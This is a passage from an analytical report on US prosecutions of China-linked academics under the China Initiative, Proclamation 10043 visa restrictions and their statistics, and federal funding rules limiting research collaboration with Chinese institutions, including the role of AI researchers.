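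In slides about the case, Chen recalls an FBI official telling a news conference that he had accepted about $29 million in foreign funding, the figure that stuck in the public mind. An agent at Chen's house told his wife that Chen had taken $19 million and, when she asked where the money was, said it was at MIT. According to Universal Hub's *MIT professor gets his life back*, his lawyers complained that one contract he had supposedly hidden was between a Chinese university and an entire MIT department. The defence also submitted a statement from another professor in the field, who said that researchers often left funding off federal forms for lack of space. That argument is weaker, because lack of space doesn't explain why a researcher would list one source and omit another.

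Prosecutors dropped every charge on 20 January 2022, before the case reached trial. Rachael Rollins, the new US attorney in Massachusetts, said in a statement published by the Department of Justice (2022) that her office had obtained new information about whether the alleged omissions mattered to the grant review, and could no longer prove its case. She did not describe the information. Press reports at the time said that Energy Department officials had told prosecutors the grant application did not require Chen to disclose the ties in question. If so, prosecutors could have learned this from the department, the alleged victim, before they charged him.

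Chen kept his job, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2022) still introduced him as the holder of a named MIT chair that April. But *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* (Thomas, 2022) describes how his research programme broke down during the year he was under indictment and his postdoctoral researchers moved to other groups. In his first interview after the charges were dismissed, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Chen was unsure whether he would ever feel safe applying for federal money again.

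### Franklin Tao and the fraud theory

Tao's case began with a quarrel over authorship. In the appeals court's majority opinion, *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, Moritz (2024) recounts how a visiting scholar at Kansas demanded $300,000 from Tao and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". After he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later made more accusations while posing as other people. Investigators found no espionage but did find a job offer from China.

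Tao, a chemist who studied catalysts, had applied in 2017 to Changjiang Scholars, a talent programme of China's Ministry of Education. By January 2018 the ministry had chosen him for a post at Fuzhou University. The last draft of his contract called for full-time work, although he already had a full-time job in Kansas. In return, it offered a salary of about $85,000 a year, $3 million for research and $1.5 million for equipment.

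He plainly tried to hide the offer. He asked a Kansas colleague how to divide his time between two universities, but said the second was in Germany. He spent most of the spring of 2019 in China, recruiting students and planning a laboratory, but told his head of department that he was in Germany. Fuzhou's president had advised him to leave nothing in writing. Still, prosecutors produced no signed contract and no evidence that Fuzhou had paid him.

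Prosecutors charged Feng Tao with seven counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements, and withdrew one of each before trial. In 2022 a jury convicted him on three fraud counts and one false-statement count and acquitted him on the other four. Judge Julie Robinson then threw out the fraud convictions. FindLaw's *United States of America v. Feng Tao* reproduces her order, the most careful account of why the fraud theory failed.

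To convict Tao of wire fraud, prosecutors had to prove that he had lied to obtain money or property. They said he had obtained federal grants and his University of Kansas salary this way.

Robinson started with the grants. Under the law that applied in Kansas, someone who did the promised work well could still commit fraud if the victim would have refused the deal had it known the truth. In one case she discussed, a man hid a murder conviction to get work as a school bus driver. He was a competent driver, but the school district would not have hired him if it had known about the conviction. The question for Tao was therefore whether the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy would have turned him down.

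Officials from both agencies said that no policy barred grant holders from taking foreign posts or joining talent programmes. They would have wanted to know about foreign research funding, to check that he had enough time for the project and that two funders were not paying for the same work. But no witness testified that this check would have lost him the grant or changed its size. The Energy Department's programme manager added that verifying his other jobs was not part of her role.

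Robinson also relied on timing, but her order is inconsistent about it. It states that the agencies had awarded the grants before Tao became a Changjiang Scholar, yet its chronology shows that the ministry had chosen him by January 2018 and that the agencies made their awards in June and September. Only the applications came earlier, in October and December 2017. Between the applications and the awards, both agencies asked Tao to update his list of research support, and he left Fuzhou off both times. Prosecutors had a better argument on timing than the order suggests, but they still lacked a witness who would say that the omission had changed the outcome.

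The salary theory failed for a different reason. Kansas had hired Tao in 2014, years before the alleged scheme, so he had not used it to obtain the job. Prosecutors replied that he had lied to keep his pay, but Robinson held that keeping something is not the same as obtaining it. Otherwise, almost any employee who deceived an employer while drawing a salary could face federal fraud charges. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 1987 that the fraud statutes protect property, not a general right to honesty. Witnesses from Kansas testified that the university manages conflicts of interest and does not normally dismiss people for them.

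Prosecutors fell back on arguing that the agencies and the university had not received what they paid for, but the record was against them here too. The Energy Department's manager had praised Tao's output in an internal note in June 2019, during the alleged fraud. The National Science Foundation's witness knew of no complaint about his work. Kansas had given him a research prize that April, which his wife collected because he was in China. The funders had received the research they paid for, and nobody had shown that they would have withheld the money if Tao had been honest.

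### The false statement that did not matter

Robinson upheld only one conviction. It concerned an annual Kansas form that Tao had signed in September 2018, certifying that he had reported his outside commitments, although he had left the disclosure section blank. Robinson sentenced him to time served and two years' supervised release. Tao appealed, and in July 2024 the appeals court reversed the conviction by two votes to one.

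The majority assumed that the form was false and asked only whether the falsehood was *material*, meaning capable of influencing a federal agency's decision. Materiality requires an actual decision that the falsehood could have influenced. Kansas used these forms to prepare grant applications but never sent them to the agencies. Tao last applied in 2017, and both agencies had already awarded the money when he signed the form, the Energy Department only a week before. No application was pending, so the form could not have affected a funding decision.

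Robinson had reasoned that the form mattered anyway because the National Science Foundation relied on Kansas to manage conflicts of interest. The majority answered that the foundation's conflict policy covered only certain financial interests above $10,000. Prosecutors had not shown that Tao had such an interest, and the Energy Department had no such policy. The government also pointed out that both agencies had suspended his grants. Moritz sharply rejected that argument because the suspensions came after the indictment, and the government cannot make a statement material by prosecuting someone for it.

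Judge Mary Beck Briscoe dissented because she thought the majority had taken too narrow a view. She argued that the agencies were still paying for Tao's research when he signed the form, and that a funder wants to know about a researcher's other commitments. She also cited a precedent that a lie can be material even when the official has already made up their mind. The majority read that precedent as covering only officials who have privately decided but have not yet ruled. The disagreement is narrower than headlines about Tao's vindication suggested, since he might well have lost if he had signed the same form while an application was pending.

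Kansas put Tao on leave when agents arrested him in August 2019, and he later lost his post. After the ruling, he asked for the job back, according to Times Higher Education's *Kansas chemist gets final acquittal in China ties case* (2024).

### How a 2025 ruling changed the law

Part of the reasoning behind Hu's acquittal is no longer valid. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States*. A contractor had won painting work in Philadelphia by pretending to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, and the state was satisfied with the painting. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the court unanimously upheld the fraud convictions, ruling that a person who obtains money through a material lie commits wire fraud even if the victim gets full value.

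Judge Varlan's first reason for acquitting Hu, that NASA had received its research and suffered no harm, would probably fail today. NASA was also legally banned from funding collaboration with China, so a prosecutor could argue strongly that a hidden Chinese post was material to its funding decision. Varlan's second reason, that Hu had not understood the ban to cover his job, would still hold. Tao's acquittal looks safer, because Robinson had already applied a rule much like the one the Supreme Court adopted and had found no evidence that Tao would have lost the grants if he had been honest.

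Showing that the funder got its research is therefore no longer a sufficient defence. A researcher who hides a post that would have disqualified them from a grant can commit fraud however good the research is. The Supreme Court has not settled how much a lie must matter. It described materiality as a demanding test but did not choose between two versions of it. One requires that a reasonable person would care about the lie, and the other that the lie goes to the heart of the bargain. Many undisclosed affiliations would meet the first standard but perhaps not the second.

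### Charles Lieber

Lieber, a nanoscientist and the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, was the best-known academic the initiative charged, and he was not of Chinese descent. He had signed a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan. The contract offered him up to $50,000 a month, about $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department were paying for much of his work at Harvard.

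Prosecutors never charged him with defrauding those funders, so whether they had received their research was not at issue. They charged him with two counts of making false statements, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report a Chinese bank account. As in Tao's case, the false-statement counts required proof of a knowing and material lie. The tax and bank account counts depended on whether he had knowingly left out income and an account.

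Materiality was much easier to prove against Lieber than against Tao, who had left a section blank on a university form that no agency read. Lieber's statements answered questions from two federal agencies that were looking into whether he had taken part in the Thousand Talents Plan. In 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that nobody had ever asked him to join. When the National Institutes of Health made inquiries soon afterwards, he caused Harvard to reply that he had never taken part. Jurors also saw the contract, his correspondence with Wuhan, and a recording of an interview after his arrest in which he admitted that the Chinese university had paid him partly in cash.

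The jury convicted Lieber on all six counts in December 2021. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution for unpaid tax. Lieber, who had cancer, had by then retired from Harvard. In 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. The prosecution was meant to protect American research, but the felony conviction may have left one of the country's leading chemists with few American job offers.

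In 2022, Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, was also cleared of the allegations about his federal grant, but a jury convicted him over his tax returns and an unreported bank account. Other defendants pleaded guilty, including Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas who had faced 59 counts. Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022) reports that the day after the Chen dismissal, prosecutors agreed to drop 58 of them in return for his guilty plea to one false statement to the FBI.

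Some disclosure cases were strong. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, admitted lying on applications for federal medical research grants while taking Chinese funding, and received 37 months in prison. Prosecutors dropped other cases before trial. The Cleveland Clinic fired Qing Wang, a heart researcher, the day after his arrest for allegedly hiding Chinese funding. Prosecutors dropped his case in the summer of 2021, and his lawyer said Wang had disclosed the money all along, in documents the government had not checked.

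### Visiting researchers with military ties

In the five visa-fraud cases of 2020, the government accused the defendants of falsely answering a question on the American visa form about whether they had ever served in the military. The defendants were Juan Tang at the University of California, Davis, Chen Song at Stanford, Xin Wang at the University of California, San Francisco, Lei Guan at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Kaikai Zhao at Indiana University. The government had to prove that each of them knew the answer was false when they gave it.

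This was difficult because the Chinese armed forces run hospitals and universities with many civilian staff. A doctor at a military hospital may wear a uniform and hold a rank-like grade without ever being a soldier in the ordinary sense. Prosecutors had photographs of Tang in uniform, but her lawyers maintained that she was a civilian. Before her trial, the defence obtained a draft report in which FBI analysts doubted whether the question was clear enough for scientists at such institutions. A jury that heard this could easily have concluded that an honest applicant might answer "no".

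Tang's trial was due to start on 26 July 2021, but days before, prosecutors dropped her case and the other four. The Justice Department cited "recent developments" and the interests of justice. Officials also said the defendants had already spent about a year in detention or under restrictions, as long as any sentence they were likely to receive. The second explanation may be true, but the FBI report explains the timing better.

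Some of the five cases were stronger than others. According to the charging papers, Wang told border officers that he still held a technician's grade in the Chinese army equivalent to major, though his visa application said his service had ended in 2016. He also said his supervisor at a military university had told him to study the layout of his San Francisco laboratory so that they could copy it in China. A government could reasonably worry about that. But prosecutors charged him with giving a false answer on a form, and they dropped all five cases together, so no court tested the evidence against him.

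### How many worked on AI?

At least three of the academics charged between 2018 and 2022 were AI researchers, according to court papers and Justice Department announcements. None of these researchers was convicted.

Zhao was a graduate student in machine learning and artificial intelligence at Indiana University. Prosecutors alleged that he had served at the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese military's main technical university, and had attended an air force academy. His case ended in July 2021, along with the other visa cases.

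Guan, also from the National University of Defense Technology, worked on methods for training neural networks as a visiting researcher in UCLA's mathematics department. In July 2020 he refused to let FBI agents search his computer, and they later watched him throw a damaged hard drive into a rubbish container near his flat. The FBI said it was investigating whether he had sent sensitive software or technical data to China. Prosecutors charged him with destroying evidence and with visa fraud, but never with passing on technology, and they dropped the case the following summer. Nobody can now say what was on the destroyed drive, and its destruction makes his conduct look worse than that of the other visa defendants.

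Lin Yang, a biomedical engineering professor at the University of Florida, used machine learning to analyse medical images. Prosecutors brought a disclosure case against him, alleging that he had obtained a $1.75 million federal grant for software to analyse images of muscle tissue while hiding a Chinese start-up he had founded and a talent-programme post at a university in Xi'an. A grand jury indicted him on six counts of wire fraud and four of making false statements. Yang had travelled to China in August 2019 and did not return to face the charges, so they have never been tried in court.

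The number of AI cases depends on how broadly one defines the field. Turab Lookman, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was known for using machine learning to search for new materials. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying about his involvement in the Thousand Talents Plan and received five years' probation. He was a government scientist trained as a physicist, and most people would not call his an AI case.

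Prosecutors charged very few AI researchers, even on a generous count, and charged none of them with stealing AI technology. Most of the accused academics worked in medicine, chemistry, materials or engineering, where federal grants are large and come with detailed disclosure forms. The criminal cases alone could not have removed enough people from AI to change how much the two countries collaborated in the field. Any larger effect would have had to come from the cases' influence on researchers who were not charged, or from measures that affected many more people.

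| Academic | Field and institution | Charges | Outcome | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anming Hu | Nanotechnology, Tennessee | 3 wire fraud, 3 false statements | Hung jury; judge acquitted him, September 2021 | Fired in 2020; back with tenure in 2022 |
| Gang Chen | Mechanical engineering, MIT | 2 wire fraud, 1 foreign bank account, 1 false statement | Prosecutors dropped all charges, January 2022 | Kept his chair; research group broke up |
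| Franklin Tao | Chemistry, Kansas | 7 wire fraud, 3 false statements | Cleared of the last count on appeal, July 2024 | Lost his post; asked for it back |
| Charles Lieber | Chemistry, Harvard | 2 false statements, 2 tax returns, 2 foreign bank account | Convicted on all counts, December 2021 | Retired; post in Shenzhen from 2025 |
| Simon Ang | Electrical engineering, Arkansas | 59 counts | Pleaded guilty to one false statement, January 2022 | Former professor by the time of his plea |
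| Mingqing Xiao | Mathematics, Southern Illinois | Grant fraud, false statement, tax and bank account | Convicted on tax and bank account counts only, 2022 | – |
| Song Guo Zheng | Rheumatology, Ohio State | Grant fraud and false statements | Pleaded guilty to false statements | 37-month prison sentence |
| Qing Wang | Heart research, Cleveland Clinic | Hiding Chinese funding | Prosecutors dropped the case, summer 2021 | Fired the day after his arrest |
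| Juan Tang, Chen Song, Xin Wang | Medical research, three California universities | Visa fraud and, for some, related counts | Prosecutors dropped all three cases, July 2021 | – |
| Lei Guan | **AI**, UCLA | Visa fraud, destroying evidence | Prosecutors dropped the case, July 2021 | – |
| Kaikai Zhao | **AI**, Indiana | Visa fraud | Prosecutors dropped the case, July 2021 | – |
| Lin Yang | **AI** for medical images, Florida | 6 wire fraud, 4 false statements | No trial | In China since 2019 |

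## Which Chinese graduate students were refused visas, and on what grounds?

Visa rules affected thousands of Chinese students and researchers, far more than the about two dozen academics and government scientists the Justice Department charged under the China Initiative. Most of the students and researchers had not been accused of anything. The government named AI as one of the fields it was concerned about.

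In June 2018, five months before the initiative began, the State Department told its consulates to limit visas to one year for Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing. According to Axios' *The disappearing Chinese student visa* (2018), Chinese students' visas had earlier been extended from one year to five, so the new limit restored the old rule for these fields.

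A student visa only permits entry to the United States, so students could remain while enrolled even after their visas expired. The 2018 limit therefore did not force students to leave after a year, but those who visited family or went to a conference in Europe might need a new visa to return. Applicants in technical fields often faced a security check called Visas Mantis, used to identify people who might illegally export sensitive technology, and students with one-year visas could face it repeatedly. An immigration lawyer writing on the website Law and Border reports that these checks have at times taken more than a year, and that one client waited eight years.

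Edward Ramotowski, a State Department visa official, argued in 2018 that foreign students often arrive with no bad intentions but are "later co-opted to work for their government", the trade magazine Asian Hospitality reported. If he was right, consular officers could not identify the risk by asking applicants about their intentions and would need another criterion. In 2020, President Trump chose to judge applicants by the institutions where they had studied or worked.

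### The terms of Proclamation 10043

*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) used a provision of immigration law that lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival would harm American interests. Trump signed it on 29 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 June.

The ban applies to Chinese citizens who want to study or do research in the United States and have a link to an entity in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. It covers F visas, for students, and J visas, for exchange visitors such as visiting researchers. It exempts anyone coming for undergraduate study.

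An applicant has such a link if they work, study or do research at the entity, or ever did, so even a degree from fifteen years ago counts. Funding from the entity counts only if the applicant currently receives it, although guidance from the University of Massachusetts, UMass (2020), also includes past funding. The undergraduate exemption covers only applicants coming to America for undergraduate study, so it does not cover a doctoral applicant with a bachelor's degree from such an entity.

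The order defines military-civil fusion as China's efforts to divert foreign technologies to military use. Read strictly, this would exclude a university that developed weapons using only Chinese technology. The order's preamble justifies the ban by citing the risk from students associated with the Chinese army, but the ban itself doesn't require any such association.

Several groups are exempt:

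- permanent residents of the United States, and the spouses of citizens and permanent residents
- members of the American armed forces, with their spouses and children
- people whom the US must admit under international agreements, such as some travellers on United Nations business
- applicants in fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion
- people whose entry would help American law enforcement or serve the national interest

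Officials decide who qualifies for the last two exemptions. The order also leaves asylum rights intact.

### Why nobody can look up the list

The State Department has not published a list of the institutions it counts as supporting military-civil fusion or of the fields it considers harmless, and the order does not require it to. The Secretary of State has "sole discretion" to decide whom the order covers, using whatever standards he sets. The order gives applicants no right they could enforce in court.

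Keeping the list of institutions secret could help investigators, because people who knew which institutions were on it would know which links to hide. This argument is reasonable for links through research contracts and funding, which are easy to leave off a form. It is weaker for degrees, because applicants have normally already shown their transcripts to the American university that admitted them.

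Law and Border lists the "seven sons of national defence" as likely candidates. These seven universities have deep roots in the arms industry and include Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Other candidates are universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, including Sichuan University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The US government limits dealings with organisations on this list on security or foreign-policy grounds.

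A State Department paper counted more than 150 Chinese universities with credentials for classified weapons research. According to Law and Border, these include Tsinghua and Peking University. Barring graduates of all of them would shut out much of China's AI talent, but the refusal figures suggest that the department has been more selective.

The department has been more open about which fields are affected. In its fact sheet, it named AI, big data, semiconductors and quantum computing, among others, but said the list was incomplete.

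### A machine learning applicant from Beihang

Suppose a California university offers a funded doctoral place in machine learning to Lin, a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree in computer science from Beihang. Suppose also that Beihang is on the unpublished list.

Lin applies for a student visa and attends an interview at an American consulate. She is Chinese, and the undergraduate exemption does not cover her because she wants to study for a doctorate. Her years at Beihang are enough of a link, even if she was never involved in a military project. The ban requires only one link, so it still applies even though California is paying for her doctorate.

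The officer then considers the exemptions. Lin has no green card or American husband. She doesn't qualify for the exemption for harmless fields because the government has named AI as a field of concern. Officials could still admit her in the national interest, though the order gives no criteria for doing so.

An officer who is sure that the ban covers Lin will refuse her visa. If unsure, the officer can put her application into "administrative processing" while the State Department's consular bureau and the National Targeting Center, part of US Customs and Border Protection, screen it. A former State Department official quoted by Law and Border predicted that these referrals would create a backlog and make some students miss the start of term. Lin could lose her place because of such a delay, even if she is never refused under the order.

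A refusal would not accuse Lin of anything, so she would have nothing to rebut. She cannot check whether Beihang is on the list or argue that it should not be. A master's degree from London would not help, since she would still have studied at Beihang. If she hid her Beihang degree and entered the United States, she would become a priority for deportation.

The order also allowed the State Department to revoke the visas of people already in the country. If Lin had been in California in 2020, losing her visa would not have immediately ended her right to stay. But she could not have returned from a trip abroad without a new visa, and the ban would then have applied to her.

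The outcome would be harder to predict if Lin had studied at a university with no known military ties but held a China Scholarship Council scholarship. The council, a state body, supports at least 26,000 Chinese students in the United States each year, most of them doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Some scholarship holders have reported refusals, but nobody outside the government knows whether the council is on the list.

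### How many people lost visas

By 8 September 2020, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, according to an editorial by the US government broadcaster VOA. The United States had over 360,000 Chinese students, so this was roughly one in every 350. A spokeswoman quoted by India TV called the people affected "a small subset".

Consulates refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in the fiscal year from October 2020 to September 2021, the last year with a clear figure. Law and Border notes that the following year's statistics obscured the number, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the department had not disclosed refusal rates by nationality for 2023 or 2024. There is therefore no reliable public total for refusals since 2020.

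CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year, or 9 to 15% of those seeking visas. The 1,964 refusals fall well short of that. But the pandemic disrupted travel that year, and the refusal count omits people who gave up waiting or decided not to apply. CSET also made its estimate before there was much evidence about enforcement.

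Universities suspected that consulates were applying the order more widely than officials had suggested. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* relayed students' reports that officers seemed to be refusing people because of where they had earned their first degree, which the order permits. The Association of American Universities joined 40 other higher education groups in asking the State Department for a briefing, citing "troubling reports" of very broad enforcement and delays to research projects. These complaints came from institutions that wanted the students, and they don't show how often such refusals happened.

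### Judging applicants by their university

The security argument is that China's government can put pressure on students who would not otherwise spy. It has more leverage over students from institutions that work for the army, who may also know more about what the army needs. Chad Wolf, then acting Secretary of Homeland Security, said the aim was to stop students from "stealing and otherwise appropriating sensitive research". The State Department described the order as a middle way that kept universities open while excluding a few "bad apples".

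The lawyer behind Law and Border, who opposes the proclamation, has seen security checks catch scientists who were hiding ties to the Chinese army. A rule based on employers would have kept out Xin Wang, the visa-fraud defendant who said he had been told to study his San Francisco laboratory, even if he had lied about his intentions.

Consular officers could already refuse a visa to anyone they had reason to believe would illegally export technology. The proclamation mainly allowed them to refuse people they did not suspect of this. Law and Border objects that officials misdescribed the proclamation when they promised it would not affect students who came for legitimate reasons, since it does not take an applicant's reasons into account. It proposes limiting the ban to people with an illicit purpose, publishing the names of the known institutions, and spending more on counterespionage and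 visa screening.

Limiting the ban to students with illicit purposes would not answer Ramotowski's point, because students whom China recruits later have no such purpose when they apply. But his argument applies too broadly. China could pressure students from any university, especially those with family at home, so the argument supports barring either far more people or only those with a closer connection to the army. Current employment at a military university is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a bachelor's degree from a large technical university, where many students never do military work, is much weaker evidence.

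The ban also hurts American research. Most of the US-trained Chinese researchers at NeurIPS 2019 had stayed in the United States, so turning away a Beihang graduate may keep some knowledge from China but may also keep a capable researcher there permanently.

### What later administrations kept

President Biden kept the proclamation. His administration ended the China Initiative's separate approach to academics but continued to refuse visas based on applicants' institutions, and UMass still described the ban as current in August 2024. The proclamation has no expiry date, so Trump did not have to renew it when he returned to office in 2025.

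In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, particularly those of students in sensitive fields or with links to the Chinese Communist Party. The party has about 100 million members, and a family connection might count as a link, so the plan could have affected many more people than the proclamation. It also covered students already partway through their degrees in the United States.

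Trump soon softened his position, saying that Chinese students could continue to attend American universities, according to BUILA, an association of British universities' international staff. He later spoke of welcoming 600,000 of them, more than twice the 265,919 enrolled in 2024–25. The number angered some of his supporters. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion article, called for large cuts. Proclamation 10043 remained in force, so the change in tone did not help students from Beihang.

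On 16 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule ending "duration of status", which let foreign students stay for as long as their course lasted. According to Reuters' *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists* (2026), the rule admits students and exchange visitors for at most four years, after which they must apply for an extension or leave and seek readmission. Graduate students need permission to change their educational objectives or move to another university. Those who finish have 30 days, down from 60, to leave or find another legal basis for staying. The rule was due to take effect 60 days after publication, subject to congressional review.

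The department argued that it could not properly monitor the growing number of visitors, and that some students had stayed for decades. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* that the department called the old system a "loophole". David Bier of the Cato Institute said the restrictions on study and transfers had no legal basis.

The rule's limits on students apply to every nationality, and only its provisions on journalists treat Chinese citizens differently. China's foreign ministry still called the measures discriminatory. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) quotes a Chinese student who had planned to do a doctorate in computer science in the United States and now faced a dilemma. An American doctorate usually takes more than four years, so he would probably need an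 extension to finish. The 2018 limit caused trouble mainly for students who travelled, but under this rule even those who never leave the country have to seek permission to stay.

### The fall in student visas

In August 2026, several American news sites reported that the number of student visas issued to Chinese citizens had fallen by almost half. Their source was George Fishman of the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration. Fishman counted 40,034 visas, compared with an average of 73,853 in earlier years, according to The College Fix.

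The count covers only May to August 2025, the months when consulates issue most visas for the new academic year. The State Department's monthly tables, *Nonimmigrant Visa Issuances by Nationality*, list a total of 40,034 F-1 visas, the main type for students, for citizens of mainland China in that period. Consulates issued 14,409 in May, 7,917 in June, 9,108 in July and 8,600 in August.

The average comes from the same months in 2017–2019 and 2021–2024. The Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) wrongly gave the baseline as 2017 alone. Leaving out 2020 makes sense because the pandemic had almost stopped student travel. In *U.S. visas for Chinese students have all but dried up*, Elegant (2020) counted 808 visas for Chinese students from April to September 2020, down from 90,410 in the same months of 2019.

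| F-1 visas issued, May to August | Average, 2017–2019 and 2021–2024 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 73,853 | 61,075 | 40,034 | −34% |
| India | 55,717 | 58,694 | 22,149 | −62% |
| All countries | – | – | – | −36% |

By 2024, before Trump returned to office, the figure had already moved more than a third of the way from the average to its 2025 level. The figures behind the average also varied widely. For example, Chinese students received only about 47,000 visas in the summer of 2022.

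Student visas also fell for other countries in 2025. NAFSA, an association of international educators, reported that summer visas for all countries fell by 36% from the previous year, slightly more than China's 34%. *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over the whole year, however, the fall was larger for China, at 28%, than for all countries, at 23%.

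The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, lists several causes of the general decline in visas, including a pause in student interviews, heavier vetting, a travel ban on some countries and fewer consular staff. The pause began in late May and lasted into June, which may explain why China's June total was little more than half of May's. Proclamation 10043 had already been in force for five years, so it could explain a sudden drop only if officials had begun to enforce it more strictly, which the published figures would not show.

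The monthly tables are a poor guide to graduate students. F-1 visas also go to undergraduates and school pupils, whom the proclamation exempts, while many visiting researchers come on J-1 visas, of which mainland Chinese citizens received another 5,586 in those four months. The tables count only visas issued, so readers cannot tell a refusal from a decision not to apply. Esterline (2026) noted that the latest monthly figures available at the end of October were for February, so there is no official count yet for the summer of 2026.

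## How do funding rules limit joint research with Chinese institutions?

Visa rules determine who can enter the United States, but funding rules also affect researchers already there, including American citizens. Universities that want federal research money must accept the conditions attached to it, and since 2011 Congress and federal agencies have used those conditions to restrict work with China. The agencies can enforce the conditions by refusing or ending a grant, without proving a crime.

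The new conditions also fixed a weakness in the disclosure cases. Hu could argue that he had not understood NASA's ban to cover his Beijing job, and officials at Tao's trial admitted that their agencies had no rule against foreign posts. Clearer rules give researchers warning, but they also make it easier to prove that a later omission was deliberate. Universities emphasise the warning. Tam Dao oversees *research security* at Rice University, which covers the rules and checks meant to keep foreign governments from misusing publicly funded research. "We are not waiting for someone to do something bad and then nail them," he said in Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*.

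### The rules in force

NASA's ban, the basis of the case against Hu, is called the Wolf Amendment. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, added it to a 2011 spending law, and Congress has kept it in later ones. It covers only bilateral work, so an American and a Chinese scientist can both join a project that includes other countries. NASA can make an exception if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies to Congress that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The ban has little direct effect on AI, because few AI researchers depend on NASA.

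President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021, days before his first term ended. It required research agencies to standardise what they ask applicants about their jobs, affiliations and funding. According to COGR, the government published common disclosure forms in November 2023, and each researcher must certify that their answers are accurate and complete. NSPM-33 requires researchers to report foreign posts so that the funder can decide whether they are a problem, but it does not prohibit them.

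The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on federal research awards. A malign programme must have a sponsor such as the Chinese government and offer pay or other benefits in return for specified conduct, such as transferring intellectual property without permission or recruiting other scientists. NSF's rules exempt publishing, speaking at international conferences and advising students. An applicant who holds a post like the one Tao was offered could now lose the grant.

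The act also requires universities funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) to report the foreign funding they receive. NSF's *Important Notice* sets the threshold at $50,000 in gifts or contracts from a source associated with China or another "country of concern". Since 2 December 2025, applicants have also had to make further certifications when they submit a proposal (NSF, 2025).

The Defense Department keeps a list of foreign institutions, many of them Chinese, that it considers a risk to American research. Congress ordered the list in a 2018 law, and the department first published it in 2023. At first, working with a listed institution did not automatically rule out a grant, because officials assessed each project's risks and could ask the researchers to reduce them. Congress has since made such grants harder to get. McKenzie (2025) reports in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for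 Science* that the annual defence bill extended for one year a provision discouraging the department from funding fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions. Officials can still grant waivers case by case.

### What the science agreement left out

The science agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979 gives US and Chinese government agencies a framework for joint programmes. The two governments used to renew it about every five years. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions, and on 13 December they signed a new five-year version, backdated to August.

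The State Department said the new version covered only basic research and would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. The US government's list of these technologies includes AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. The new version also added protections for researchers' safety and provisions on sharing data in both directions.

The agreement is between governments, so a professor at Stanford does not need it to write a paper with someone at Tsinghua. Its narrower scope mainly affects official programmes. Agencies can still cite it to support joint work on earthquakes or influenza, but it gives them little justification for a joint AI project unless the research is clearly basic. Basic and applied research are hard to separate in AI because companies can put a new training method into a product within months.

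### Did federal money help the Chinese military?

Much of the pressure for stricter rules came from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. In 2024 the committee counted about 8,800 papers, published over roughly a decade, that acknowledged Defense Department funding and had Chinese co-authors. A second report, *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), found more than 1,400 such papers from two years, linked to grants worth over $2.5 billion. More than half of the papers involved institutions in China's defence research and industrial base.

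In one of the committee's examples, researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Texas worked with Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong University on making decisions under uncertainty. The committee said the work could be useful in electronic warfare and cyber defence. In 2024 the committee also investigated Georgia Tech's partnership with Tianjin University, which the Commerce Department had put on its Entity List in 2020. Georgia Tech announced in early September that it would withdraw from the universities' joint institute in Shenzhen, and the committee published its report criticising the partnership later that month.

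These reports show that the Defense Department was paying for research with institutions that also work for the Chinese military, which is awkward for a department preparing for a possible war with China. But they do not show how much the Chinese military gained. The $2.5 billion is the total value of the grants, many of which would have supported other work too, so it greatly overstates the spending on joint research. It is also hard to tell from a co-author's employer whether a particular paper has any military use.

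The usual reply is that the research was published, so Chinese military engineers could have read it anyway. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist who studies quantum materials, made a similar point in Science magazine, quoted by the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), an advocacy group. He sees no military use for his research in the foreseeable future, and said any practical use is so distant that it would be "sort of ludicrous" to keep the work secret. He also said that working with Chinese scientists benefits American science. One of his recent papers depended on computing resources from collaborators in China, and at conferences in Beijing he learns about experiments he would not otherwise hear of.

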